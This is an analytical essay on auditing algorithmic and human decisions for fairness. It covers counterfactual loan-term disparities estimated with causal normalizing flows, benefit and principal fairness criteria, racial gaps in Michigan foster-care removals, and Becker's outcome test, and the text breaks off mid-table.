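An auditor also has to check what the outcome column records. In the New York and Texas mortgage data, the outcome Majumdar and colleagues used was whether the bank approved the loan and the applicant accepted it. That is mostly a treatment decision, so an auditor can't infer anything about repayment from equal rates of approval and acceptance. Majumdar and colleagues treat repayment as a separate question and study it with other datasets.

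Fang and colleagues count borrowers as successful if they never fell 90 days behind on their loan payments during the period covered. That includes borrowers who were repeatedly two months late and those who kept up their payments by going without necessities. Health systems take a similar shortcut when they use spending as a measure of illness.

A stand-in for the true outcome is most misleading when it is less accurate for one group than for the other. Suppose 7.8% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 default, but the records omit 10% of the defaults in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The recorded default rate is then about 7% in both groups, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that outcomes are equal, and a larger sample would make the auditor more confident in that conclusion.

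The default data for the 2018 mortgages may contain an error of this kind, because the COVID-19 pandemic began while many borrowers were still repaying. Lenders let many borrowers pause their payments, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the pauses and disrupted reporting make their default measure less reliable. A borrower who paused could look like a defaulter or like someone who had never missed a payment, depending on how the lender recorded the pause. Granting a pause is also a treatment decision. If lenders offered pauses more readily to one group, equal default rates would partly reflect unequal treatment after the loan began.

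## Testing what would happen under the other group's terms

Even if the invented lender passed an equivalence test on repayment, the auditor would not know how many members of group 2 would have repaid $10,000. The auditor could estimate this number by building a causal model of the lender's records, then rerunning each borrower's file with the terms they would have received in the other group. Majumdar and colleagues did this with the New York mortgage, Texas mortgage, Home Credit and German Credit datasets.

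### One borrower and two hypothetical loans

Assume incomes average $35,000 in group 2 and $45,000 in group 1. The lender offers 20 cents per dollar of income, adds $1,000 for members of group 1, and makes small adjustments with no explanation in the file. These rules produce the lender's average loans of $7,000 for group 2 and $10,000 for group 1.

One borrower in group 2 earns $38,000 and received $7,500. The method has four steps:

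1. **Find what is particular to the borrower.** Their income is $3,000 above the group's average, and their loan is $100 less than the $7,600 that the rules predict.
2. **Change the group and keep those particulars.** As a member of group 1, the borrower would earn $48,000 and receive $9,600 + $1,000 − $100 = $10,500.
3. **Change the group but hold income at $38,000.** The loan becomes $7,600 + $1,000 − $100 = $8,500.
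4. **Put each loan back into the real file.** The borrower is in group 2 again and earns $38,000. The model predicts whether they would repay $10,500, and whether they would repay $8,500.

The $10,500 loan is $3,000 larger than the real one, which is the total treatment gap. The $8,500 loan is $1,000 larger, which is the direct gap. Majumdar and colleagues define a measure for each gap and another for its effect on the outcome:

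| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total treatment disparity (TTD) | The average change in a person's terms if they had belonged to the other group, including what group membership does to covariates |
| Direct treatment disparity (DTD) | The same, with covariates held fixed |
| Total treatment disparity effect (TTD-E) | The share of people whose outcome would change under the terms used for TTD |
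| Direct treatment disparity effect (DTD-E) | The share of people whose outcome would change under the terms used for DTD |

Each of the two effects consists of two flip rates: the share of defaulters who would have repaid, and the share of repayers who would have defaulted.

TTD-E is a demanding test because the borrower in the example has to repay a loan sized for an income of $48,000 while earning $38,000. Even if the model predicts that this borrower would default, a member of group 1 with the same loan might repay it.

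### Causal normalizing flows

An auditor usually has to learn the lender's rules from data, and the rules may be far more complicated than 20 cents per dollar. Majumdar and colleagues use a type of neural network that Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera developed for such questions in *Causal normalizing flows* (2023).

A normalizing flow uses exactly reversible steps to turn each record into a set of numbers that look like random noise. Like the borrower's extra $3,000 of income and missing $100 of loan, these numbers represent everything about the person that the model's rules don't explain. To create a counterfactual, the auditor computes the numbers, changes the group or the loan, and runs the flow backwards to get a new record.

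The flow is causal because each variable can depend only on the variables before it in a causal order, which runs from group to covariates to terms to outcome. The auditor must supply that order but does not need to know how the covariates affect one another. A single network learns the whole chain, whereas many earlier methods trained a separate network for each variable, so errors could build up along the chain.

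Javaloy and colleagues rely on a theorem about causal models in which the causes have no feedback loops, the equations are smooth and reversible, and the unexplained factors are independent of one another. Any two such models that reproduce the data exactly give the same counterfactuals, because they can differ only in the scale used for each unexplained factor. With a limited sample, though, no network reproduces the true distribution exactly.

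A reversible model has trouble with yes-or-no outcomes. "Repaid" describes both someone who paid easily and someone who barely managed, so the model cannot work backwards from it to a single number. Javaloy and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to such variables and treat the recorded value as the whole-number part of a continuous one. Because the random number partly determines how close each borrower came to default in the model, an auditor should not take the result for any one borrower seriously, even if the method's averages are accurate.

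### Estimates from four sets of loans

The table gives the published results. The amounts are medians, and the flip rates are for the total gap. In the mortgage data, success means that the bank and the applicant agreed on a loan. In the other two datasets it means repayment.

| Data and change | Total gap in loan size | Direct gap | Failures that become successes | Successes that become failures |
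|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, women on men's terms | +$30,000 | +$7,000 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| New York, men on women's terms | −$30,000 | −$6,000 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Texas, women on men's terms | +$19,000 | +$3,000 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Texas, men on women's terms | −$20,000 | −$4,000 | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Home Credit, women on men's terms | +7,834 rupees | −797 rupees | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| Home Credit, men on women's terms | −6,779 rupees | +857 rupees | 2.46% | 0.05% |
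| German Credit, women on men's terms | +272 marks | +133 marks | 4.25% | 2.70% |
| German Credit, men on women's terms | −238 marks | −190 marks | 12.33% | 0.97% |

On men's terms, women in the Home Credit data would also make regular payments about 1,000 rupees higher, and women in the German Credit data would have about five more weeks to repay.

The mortgage results support the paper's claim that larger offers to women would not deter many of them. Men's terms would undo 0.4% of the agreements that New York women reached, so the women's agreement rate could fall by at most 0.4 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues use the Home Credit and German Credit datasets to examine whether repayment could justify the gap as a business necessity.

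They also tested whether equalized odds, a standard fairness rule, would close the gaps. They trained a model to choose borrowers under this rule, then measured the loan terms of the people it approved. In New York, the total gap was still $28,000, because equalized odds constrains only who gets a loan.

### From flip rates to net effects

In German Credit, men's terms would rescue 4.25% of the women who defaulted and push 2.70% of the women who repaid into default. That looks like an improvement, but the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. The change in the repayment rate is

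net effect = share defaulting × defaults averted − share repaying × defaults caused

Majumdar and colleagues do not report net effects, so the figures below are calculated from their flip rates. The default shares for German Credit come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), which counts 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men as bad customers. For Home Credit, the table uses an assumed default rate of 10% for each group.

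| Data and change | Defaults averted, in points | Defaults caused, in points | Net effect on repayment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, women on men's terms | 1.50 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| German Credit, men on women's terms | 3.42 | 0.70 | +2.7 |
| Home Credit, women on men's terms | 0.02 | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| Home Credit, men on women's terms | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.2 |

All four signs suggest that smaller loans help repayment, but the German Credit figures depend on very few people. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 400 borrowers, only 15 of whom changed outcome. Two women would have avoided default and two others would have defaulted, so the net change is zero. The −0.25 appears only because women defaulted slightly less often in the full dataset than in the test set.

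On women's terms, nine men who defaulted would have repaid, and two who repaid would have defaulted. Eleven tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. Even this comparison overstates the evidence, because it treats simulated outcomes as observed. The paper also highlights that 9.1% of the defaulting men approved by its equalized-odds model would have repaid on women's terms, a percentage consistent with two men out of 22.

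An earlier study seems to confirm the pattern. In *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024) fitted simple linear equations to the German Credit dataset. They estimated that giving women men's terms would lower their odds of repaying by 9%, and that giving men women's terms would raise theirs by 10%. At the recorded default rates, the probability of repaying would fall by about 2.2 percentage points for women and rise by about 1.9 for men.

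Majumdar and colleagues cite the agreement as support for their results, but the support is weak because the two papers share three authors and a dataset. The near-perfect symmetry comes from the equations, which assume that a larger or longer loan affects women and men in the same way. The flow does not assume this, and its estimates for the two groups are far apart.

### The missing variable in German Credit

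A more basic problem with German Credit is that it does not record who is a woman. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, explains that one variable combines sex and marital status and gives single men the same code as women who are not single, so sex "cannot be recovered from the variable". The original documentation did not make this clear, and many researchers have split the data by sex anyway. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warned against doing so, but *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still does.

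The results for "women" and "men" in German Credit therefore compare two mixtures of people. They show how the method works, but an auditor can't use them as evidence of how a bank treated women. The default shares in the net-effect calculation have the same problem.

The recorded loan amounts, which date from 1973 to 1975, are also an undocumented rescaling of the real amounts in marks. Their order is correct, but we don't know how much money a gap of 272 represents.

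The sample deliberately contains far more bad loans than the bank had, and the net effect depends on the default rate. If the flip rates for men were the same at every default rate, women's terms would help men only where more than about 7% of them default. At a default rate of 5%, the gain of 2.7 points would become a loss of 0.3 points.

Home Credit is left as the only usable evidence on repayment, and its net effects are about two borrowers in every thousand.

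### Whether repayment justifies the difference

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that women received worse terms, which repayment does not explain, and that men received terms that looked better but made them more likely to default. In their view, a difference in treatment may be discriminatory if it does not improve the outcome.

The finding about women is less clear by that standard, because women in the Home Credit data probably repaid slightly more often under the terms they received than they would have under men's terms. A lender could argue that the smaller loans helped them somewhat.

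The defence still fails because it doesn't justify giving women smaller loans than men. To justify that, smaller loans would have to improve repayment more for women than for men, and in Home Credit they appear to help both groups about equally. A lender that cared only about repayment would have a reason to offer smaller loans to everyone, but not to offer them only to women.

Comparing average effects for women and men also cannot settle whether the lender was right to base loan sizes on covariates such as employment and education. In Home Credit, the total gap arises entirely through such factors, since the direct gap runs slightly the other way. To defend this gap, the lender would need to show that smaller loans help people with weaker finances more than they help people with stronger ones.

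Repayment also doesn't measure everything a borrower gains from a loan. If men's terms caused two more defaults per 1,000 women, the other 998 would each have had about 7,800 rupees more to spend on whatever they borrowed for. None of the four datasets records what that money would have achieved. An auditor who looks only at repayment will nearly always favour smaller loans, because they are easier to repay. Majumdar and colleagues estimate borrowers' interest costs when they test corrected versions of the data, but a smaller loan reduces those costs too.

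### Hidden factors and unfamiliar loans

The estimates depend on the file containing every important factor that affects both the terms and the outcome. Suppose loan officers read each applicant's business plan and lend $10,000 for good plans and $7,000 for poor ones, but do not record their assessments. People with good plans repay more often, regardless of how much they borrow. In a model that omits plan quality, larger loans would appear to make people more likely to repay, so the model would predict too few defaults if group 2 got $10,000.

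When an outside auditor lacks some of the lender's information, the missing factor can distort estimates of both the direct gap and the effect of any loan.

The selective labels problem can also create hidden differences. If the lender behind the Home Credit data held women to a higher standard, the women it approved would be stronger borrowers than the men in ways the data may not record. The total gap would then mix the effect of sex with the effect of stricter selection.

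The method also needs overlap: every combination of covariates and terms it uses must have some chance of occurring in the data. Majumdar and colleagues report that women's and men's loan terms cover similar ranges, which is reassuring but not enough to establish overlap. Some women may receive large loans while women who earn $38,000 never do, and the model would then have to extrapolate to predict how such a woman would fare with a $10,500 loan. The risk is greater for the total gap than for the direct one, because the total gap pairs a person's real income with a loan meant for a different income.

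An auditor can look for several signs of failure:

- **Few similar borrowers.** For each hypothetical loan, the auditor counts the real people with similar covariates who received similar terms. If there are hardly any, the model is extrapolating.
- **Unstable results.** The auditor refits the model on different random parts of the data. An effect of 0.2 points means little if it changes sign between runs.
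- **Effects on the past.** A loan cannot change whether someone paid their bills the year before. If the auditor leaves earlier payments out of the covariates, puts them in place of repayment and still finds an "effect" of loan size, a factor missing from the model probably influences both.
- **Fragility.** The auditor adds an invented hidden factor, as Jung and colleagues did for police stops, and finds out how strong it must be to reverse the result. For an effect as small as Home Credit's, a weak one may be enough.

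Passing these checks would not prove the model right, because different causal models can fit the same records equally well. Majumdar and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic loans, for which they knew the true equations. With 5,000 borrowers, half of them women, the method estimated the total gap in women's loan sizes to within about 2% but understated the direct gap by about a fifth. The synthetic data satisfied the model's causal assumptions and included five times as many borrowers as German Credit.

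### Objections to changing someone's group

Auditors using this method ask what loan a woman would have received if she had been a man, and there are three reasons to doubt that this question has a definite answer.

Asking what would have happened if a woman applying for a loan had been a man leaves unclear when the change happens. If she had been a man from birth, she might have had a different education, job and family, and might never have applied. If the only change were the sex listed on her application form, her income would be the same. The direct gap is close to the second version, which an auditor can test by changing the form. The total gap needs something like the first, which no experiment could produce. Some statisticians refuse to call something a cause unless it can be manipulated, at least in principle.

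Another objection is that the covariates may be part of group membership itself. Suppose being Black in a particular city partly consists of growing up in certain neighbourhoods and facing certain employers. Then "the same person, with the same history, but white" may not describe anyone. Holding covariates fixed can also change what they mean. A five-year career break is common among mothers and rare among fathers, so changing only the applicant's sex pairs an ordinary woman with an unusual man, and a lender may read the break differently on his application.

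The third objection is that the model assumed a borrower who earned $3,000 more than the group 2 average would also have earned $3,000 more than the group 1 average. The traits that helped this borrower in group 2 might have helped less, or more, in group 1. Data can't verify the assumption, because no one can be observed as a member of both groups.

These objections mainly weaken the claim that a particular woman would have received a particular loan. They weaken the estimate of how loans affect repayment much less, because that estimate changes only the loan and keeps the woman's group and covariates fixed. The change of group is used only to choose which loan to test. An auditor who distrusts that step can choose the loan another way, such as by using the terms given to real men with similar finances or by adding the $3,000 difference between the groups' averages. The auditor can also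 report the total gap as a description of how much less one group received, without claiming anything about what would have happened if someone had belonged to the other group.

### Trying the terms on real borrowers

The lender controls the terms, so it can test the model's predictions directly. Majumdar and colleagues suggest small studies in which a lender changes the terms for some of its customers and observes the results.

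To run this test well, the lender would randomly offer some approved applicants in both groups the larger loan and the rest the smaller one. Random assignment balances hidden factors such as the quality of business plans. Including both groups shows whether women and men respond differently, and avoids setting anyone's terms by sex. Applicants should be free to borrow less than the offer, since the larger loan may harm some of them. The lender could also ask borrowers what they did with the money, which would provide some of the information missing from repayment records.

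A small study, however, would find only large effects. Detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points in a 10% default rate takes about 350,000 people on each set of terms, according to the sample-size formula for an ordinary significance test. With 500 on each, the lender could reliably detect only a change of about five points or more. That is enough to catch a serious mistake, such as the invented lender's 92% repayment rate falling to 84% on $10,000 loans.

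Even a very large trial could not confirm the two flip rates, because each borrower gets only one loan. If repayment fell from 920 borrowers in 1,000 to 840 with larger loans, those loans might have caused 80 defaults and averted none, or caused 120 and averted 40. The flow gives a single answer by assuming that people with identical records and identical terms can only flip in the same direction. It therefore cannot represent two such borrowers if one needs the full $10,000 to buy a van and the other could not repay that much.

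## Comparing people who would benefit equally

A decision-maker who treats group 1 more often than group 2 can defend the gap by showing that group 1 benefits more from the treatment. An auditor can check this defence by comparing people from the two groups who would benefit equally. If those in one group are treated more often than those in the other, differences in benefit cannot explain the whole gap.

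### Benefit fairness

Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, start from the expected benefit of treating someone, given the person's group and covariates:

b = P(Y = 1 if treated | G, X) − P(Y = 1 if untreated | G, X)

A decision rule satisfies benefit fairness if, at every value of b,

P(T = 1 | b, G = 1) = P(T = 1 | b, G = 2)

Suppose surgery would raise some patients' chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The hospital must then operate on the same share of these patients in each group. Overall surgery rates may still differ between groups, because one group may have a larger share of patients who would benefit a lot.

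The formula alone does not make the hospital choose the patients who gain most. A hospital that operated only on those with the least to gain would satisfy it, provided it did so equally in both groups. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore add an algorithm for allocating treatment:

1. Estimate b for every combination of group and covariates.
2. If there is enough treatment for everyone with a positive b, treat all of them and nobody else.
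3. If there is not enough, find the value of b at which the treatment runs out, and treat everyone above it.
4. Hold a lottery among the people exactly at that value, with the same odds in each group.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and can do 300 operations. If 200 patients are above the cutoff and 250 are exactly at it, 100 operations remain for those 250, so each has a 40% chance of surgery. Giving all 100 to patients from group 1 would save as many lives but violate benefit fairness. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that no other rule with the same budget achieves more good outcomes than their algorithm, so a hospital that knows b can be fair in this sense without reducing the number of good outcomes.

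However, b can depend on a person's group. If women gain less on average than men with the same records, a hospital can operate on the men, refuse the women and still satisfy benefit fairness. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in Manhart, ruling that an employer could not charge each woman more for her pension because women live longer on average. An employer could therefore satisfy benefit fairness and still commit disparate treatment.

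### Surgery and ventilators

Plecko and Bareinboim illustrate the criterion with invented cancer patients, half of them women. Doctors grade each patient's illness from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by a third of that grade, for women and men alike. A patient graded 0.9 gains 30 percentage points and one graded 0.3 gains 10. The hospital operates on everyone graded above 0.5. Because the women tend to have milder disease, this policy gives surgery to 75% of the men and 25% of the women, yet it satisfies benefit fairness.

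They also analysed records of 50,827 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, excluding those ventilated on arrival. Doctors put 10.6% of these patients on a ventilator within 48 hours. The outcome was the patient's average oxygen saturation over the following three hours, with a penalty for levels below 97%.

Men were 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get a ventilator, and 1.6 points of that gap remained with age and illness held fixed. When the researchers split the patients into tenths by estimated benefit, women were less likely than men to get a ventilator in every tenth. The researchers' algorithm would ventilate everyone in the top tenth and 60% of the next hundredth, using the same number of ventilators. The gap would then fall to 0.9 points, with 0.1 points remaining after holding age and illness fixed.

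The comparison depends on how accurate the estimates of benefit are. The model used each patient's sex, age, breathing rate, blood oxygen and a general severity score. It did not account for whether a patient had refused a ventilator, for instance. Oxygen levels three hours later are also a weak measure of benefit, since a ventilator can raise them without improving the patient's chance of survival.

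### When the difference in benefit is itself unfair

In the surgery example, women have milder disease because regular screening finds their cancer earlier. The doctors decide that this is an unfair reason for women to get fewer operations. Plecko and Bareinboim propose a stronger criterion for such cases, called causal benefit fairness. The decision-maker identifies how group membership unfairly affects benefit, estimates what each person's benefit would be without that effect, and applies the algorithm to the adjusted estimates.

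For the women, this means estimating how severe their disease would have been if doctors had diagnosed them as late as the men. The estimate assumes that the women would still have ranked in the same order of severity, so the woman with the most severe disease would have remained the most severe case. Nobody can check this assumption, or the earlier one about the borrower who earned $3,000 more than the group average.

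A hospital can also keep the real benefits and limit the gap directly by using a different cutoff for each sex. Plecko and Bareinboim give an example with a limit of 20 percentage points. They do not report how many additional deaths either approach would cause, so the table shows numbers calculated from their equations for 500 men and 500 women, with 500 operations in each case.

| Rule | Men operated on | Women operated on | Men saved | Women saved | Total saved |
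|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fairness | 75% | 25% | 97 | 28 | 125 |
| Gap limited to 20 points | 60% | 40% | 83 | 39 | 122 |
| Causal benefit fairness | 50% | 50% | 72 | 44 | 116 |

Causal benefit fairness closes the gap in surgery but saves nine fewer lives. The hospital seems to have little reason to accept that here, because early diagnosis is good for women. The adjustment puts a woman with mild disease ahead of a sicker man because she *might* have been sicker.

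The stronger criterion is more appealing when a group benefits less because of earlier mistreatment. Ambulance delays, for example, may have reduced how much Black heart attack patients could benefit from clot-dissolving drugs. Benefit fairness would permit a lower treatment rate for these patients. But the lost benefit would be restored by faster ambulances, not by giving late arrivals the drugs as if they had arrived early.

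Treatment can also change how qualified people are for later decisions. Lear and Zhang (2025) studied such repeated decisions in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*. They count a policy as fair in the long term if both groups can expect the same total gain in qualifications, and they find that this goal does not necessarily conflict with benefit fairness.

### Principal fairness

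Expected benefit is an average over people with similar records, and a treatment may save one of them and do nothing for another. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, instead sort people by how the decision would actually affect them. Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain people before trial. The outcome is whether the person commits a new crime before the case ends, which can happen even in detention. This gives four types of people, and principal fairness requires the judge to detain the same share of each type in every group:

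P(T = 1 | type, G = A) = P(T = 1 | type, G = B)

The judge in their example meets this requirement:

| Type | New crime if detained | New crime if released | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | No | Yes | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | Yes | No | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
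| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone | | | 250 of 500 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

Group A's overall detention rate is higher only because it has more dangerous people and fewer safe ones. Suppose a critic notices the six-point gap and persuades the judge to close it by detaining 30 more people from group B, all of whom turn out to be of the safe type:

| Type | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
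|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | 30 of 150 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The overall rates now match, so the judge satisfies demographic parity. But 30 people in group B are in jail although they would have committed no crime whether jailed or released.

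Equalized odds resembles principal fairness but groups people by what they did, which partly depends on what the judge decided. In the first table, the judge detained 60% of the 250 people in group A who committed a new crime and 50% of the 200 in group B who did. These recorded offenders are a mixture of dangerous people, preventable people whom the judge released and backlash people whom the judge detained, and dangerous people make up more of the mixture in group A. An auditor using equalized odds would wrongly conclude that the judge is harsher on group A's offenders.

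A variant called counterfactual equalized odds groups people by what they would do if released. It still combines the dangerous and preventable types, whose combined detention rates in the first table are 66% in group A and 62% in group B. If nobody could commit a crime in detention, the dangerous and backlash types would not exist, and this variant would be the same as principal fairness.

Principal fairness can also require a decision-maker to use group membership. Imai and Jiang describe a score that is unrelated to anyone's type but tends to be higher in one group. A judge who detains everyone scoring at least 0.4 detains 84% of each type in the high-scoring group and 36% in the other. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 for the high-scoring group alone makes both rates 36%. This satisfies principal fairness, though a court might well call the separate cutoffs disparate treatment. Dropping the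 irrelevant score would be a better solution.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures violations of the criterion as the largest difference between groups' decision rates within a type. If judges see a computer's risk score in a randomly chosen set of cases, an auditor can compare those cases with the rest to find out whether the score made the judges' decisions fairer.

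### Why the two criteria disagree

The surgery rule satisfies benefit fairness but violates principal fairness. Of the patients whom surgery would save, the hospital operates on seven-eighths of the men but only half of the women. More of the women whom surgery would save have mild disease, and doctors cannot tell them apart from the many other mild cases in which surgery makes no difference.

Plecko and Bareinboim conclude that decision-makers cannot satisfy principal fairness, because doctors have to act on what they know. This is a good reason not to accuse these doctors of bias, but it is a weaker defence of the hospital, which decides what information its doctors have.

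Suppose an agency has 300 training places and two groups of 1,000 jobseekers. In each group, 300 people would find work only with training. The agency can identify these people in group 1 from their answers to a questionnaire, but the answers don't help it identify them in group 2. Everyone in group 2 therefore has the same expected benefit of 30 percentage points, and the agency gives all the places to the 300 people it identified in group 1. This satisfies benefit fairness, and no other allocation would put more people in work. But none of the 300 people in group 2 who need training to find work receive it.

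Kallus and Zhou (2019) warn about this problem in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, since the organisation that allocates the treatment usually also chooses what information to collect. An auditor should therefore try to estimate how many of the people in each group who would benefit actually receive the treatment, even if the decision-maker has allocated it exactly according to expected benefit.

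### Estimating benefit that nobody can observe

As with the flip rates for loans, even a large trial cannot show how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms. If 70% of trained jobseekers and 60% of untrained ones find work, the average benefit is 10 percentage points. But training may have helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 40% and harmed 30%, for example by keeping them from applying for jobs.

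Expected benefit avoids this difficulty because it needs only averages. An auditor can estimate the average effect for each subgroup, such as women under 30 without a diploma, and compare treatment rates across subgroups with the same average. However, benefit fairness treats a subgroup in which training helps 10% and harms nobody the same as one in which it helps 40% and harms 30%.

Testing for principal fairness requires knowing how many people are of each type, so researchers usually assume the treatment never harms anyone. Under this assumption, a 10-point average benefit means exactly 10% of people benefit. The assumption is reasonable for an offer of training but doubtful for surgery. It would be wrong for the invented lender's smaller loans, because some borrowers can repay only if they get the full $10,000.

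The assumption makes it possible to estimate what share of the people who would benefit get the treatment:

share reached = benefit among the people treated ÷ benefit if everyone were treated

Suppose an agency trains 400 of the 1,000 jobseekers in group 2. The expected benefit is 20 percentage points for those 400 and 5 points for the other 600. Training then helps 80 of the 400 and would have helped 30 of the 600, so the agency reaches 80 of the 110 people who would benefit, or 73%.

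Kallus and Zhou also cover the case where the treatment may harm up to a chosen share of people. Each person harmed cancels out one who benefits in the average effect, so more people may benefit than the average suggests. If training could harm up to 5% of people, it would help between 80 and 100 of the jobseekers who got it, and would have helped between 30 and 60 of the others. The agency would then be reaching between 57% (80 of 140) and 77% (100 of 130) of those who would benefit. If the same calculation for group 1 gave 80% to 90%, the agency would be reaching a larger share of group 1 even in the worst case. If it gave 70% to 85%, the ranges would overlap and the auditor could not tell which group was reached better.

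Kallus and Zhou applied this method to a French trial that randomly offered jobseekers a public training programme. The comparison included about 7,950 people, and the average effect was only 2.3 percentage points. Kallus and Zhou asked who would get training if it went to the people with the highest predicted benefit. Among those who would benefit, they found little or no difference by nationality or gender in the share who would get training. But the share was lower for people over 26 than for younger people, by up to 10 percentage points. Some older people whom training would help would miss out, while places went to some young people whom it would not help.

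The possible range was wide because so few people benefit. If training harms nobody, an average effect of 2.3 points means it helps 2.3% of jobseekers. If it harms 2%, it helps 4.3%, nearly twice as many. When a treatment's average effect is small, harm to even a few people can overturn an auditor's conclusion.

### When the decision-maker knows more than the file

Without a trial, factors missing from the file, such as a loan officer's opinion of a business plan, can distort even estimates of average effects. Kallus and Zhou's bounds allow for harm, but they still assume that the data come from a trial or that the file contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.

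One solution is to calculate the worst cases. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) does this for foster care in Michigan. It examines whether investigators remove Black and white children from home at the same rate when the children face the same risk there. Investigators removed 3.4% of the children they investigated, and nobody knows what would have happened to those children if they had stayed at home.

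The researchers counted children as at risk if they would face another investigation within six months of being left at home. Among investigated Black children, 13.9% stayed at home and had another investigation. The true risk is therefore between 13.9%, if none of the removed children would have had another investigation, and 18.1%, if all of them would have. By the same reasoning, the risk for white children is between 16.4% and 19.4%. Whatever the true figures within those ranges, investigators removed Black children 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points more often than white children at the same risk.

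These bounds hold regardless of what the investigators noticed but did not record in their files. They are narrow only because removal is rare. For the lender that refused 20% of its applicants, the same reasoning gives a 20-point range, which is usually too wide to be useful.

### Investigators assigned almost at random

Baron and colleagues used the way Michigan assigns cases to get a more precise estimate. Each call about abuse or neglect goes to the hotline screener who has waited longest, who decides whether it deserves an investigation. If so, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to seek the child's removal. Local offices mostly assign investigators by rotation, so chance largely determines whether a family gets a strict or lenient one. The researchers left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports, for which offices choose the investigator.

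If an investigator never removed any children, all of their cases would stay at home, and those children's later investigations would show the average risk among all investigated children. The study did not need such an investigator. Many of its 814 investigators removed very few children, so the researchers could extend the trend among them to a removal rate of zero. They estimated the average risk at 15.5% for Black children and 17.5% for white children.

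At the same level of risk, investigators removed Black children 1.7 percentage points more often than white children. The gap was only 1.0 point in an ordinary regression that adjusted for the facts on file. When the hotline stage is included, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than those about white children at the same risk. Hotline screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of that difference.

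The method assumes that investigators affect later maltreatment only by removing children. They can also refer families to services such as parenting classes, which might reduce the risk at home. But few families use these services. Baron and colleagues calculated that about 60% would have to use them for the services to account for the gap, compared with the 5% to 10% typical of one common programme.

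### Which children the gap harms

The gap was much larger among children at risk:

| Investigated children | Black children removed | White children removed |
|---|---|---|
| At risk at home | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Not at risk at home | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Baron and colleagues suggest that the greater harm may be to white children, whom investigators leave in dangerous homes. Many people instead see the high removal rate among Black children as evidence that agencies break up Black families too readily. Baron and colleagues cite earlier Michigan studies of borderline cases, in which foster care reduced later maltreatment and crime and improved children's schooling. They roughly estimate that cutting the removal rate for Black children to the white rate would widen the gap between Black and white adults' conviction rates by 10%.

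White investigators may be too lenient with white parents. Among children at risk, these investigators removed Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than white children, while Black investigators removed Black children 5.7 points less often than white children. Most investigators in Michigan are white, so overall, Black children at risk are removed more often.

The case that white children are the main victims is weaker than the table suggests, because most investigated children are not at risk. Of every 1,000 Black children investigated, about 155 are at risk and 845 are not. If investigators had removed Black children at the same rates as white children, they would have left at home about nine more of the children at risk and seven more of those not at risk. The difference among children not at risk was not statistically significant, so the true number could be close to zero rather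 than seven. If seven is accurate, though, more than two-fifths of the additional removals took Black children from homes that were safe by the study's own measure. The gap would then harm those children as well as white children left in dangerous homes.

The study also compares children at equal risk of maltreatment at home, who may not benefit equally from foster care. A child in foster care cannot be maltreated at home, so for that outcome alone, the children at risk are those who benefit from removal. But two children at equal risk may gain very different amounts in schooling or happiness, and one may end up worse off. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of foster care may vary from place to place and that a full accounting would include what parents lose.

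Errors in the data may hide part of the gap. If people report Black families to the hotline too readily, another investigation is a less reliable sign of danger for Black children, and the study would understate the disparity. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that the race investigators record differs from self-reported race for 8% to 9% of children, and that these errors conceal about 24% of the disparity in removals.

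How to interpret a shrinking gap also depends on who loses. In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that the national gap narrowed between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies removed fewer Black children who were at risk at home. If foster care protects such children, agencies narrowed the gap mainly by protecting fewer of them.

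## Profit tests and the search for a less unequal alternative

An auditor often can't estimate how much each person would benefit from a treatment, but the economist Gary Becker proposed a way to detect a double standard from results alone, now called the outcome test. If the borrowers a lender approves in one group repay more often than those it approves in another, the lender probably held the first group to a higher standard. Without discrimination, Becker argued, approved borrowers should repay at the same rate whatever their group. By that reasoning, the invented lender used the same standard for everybody, since 92% of borrowers in each group repaid.

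### One bar and two averages

The reasoning fails because a lender's standard, or bar, is the weakest applicant it will accept, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone it accepts. Suppose the lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying and gets 1,000 applicants from each group:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 150 |
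| 90% | 300 | 450 |
| 80% | 200 | 400 |

The next table shows what happens under three lending rules.

| Rule | Lowest chance accepted (groups 1, 2) | Approved (1, 2) | Repaid (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
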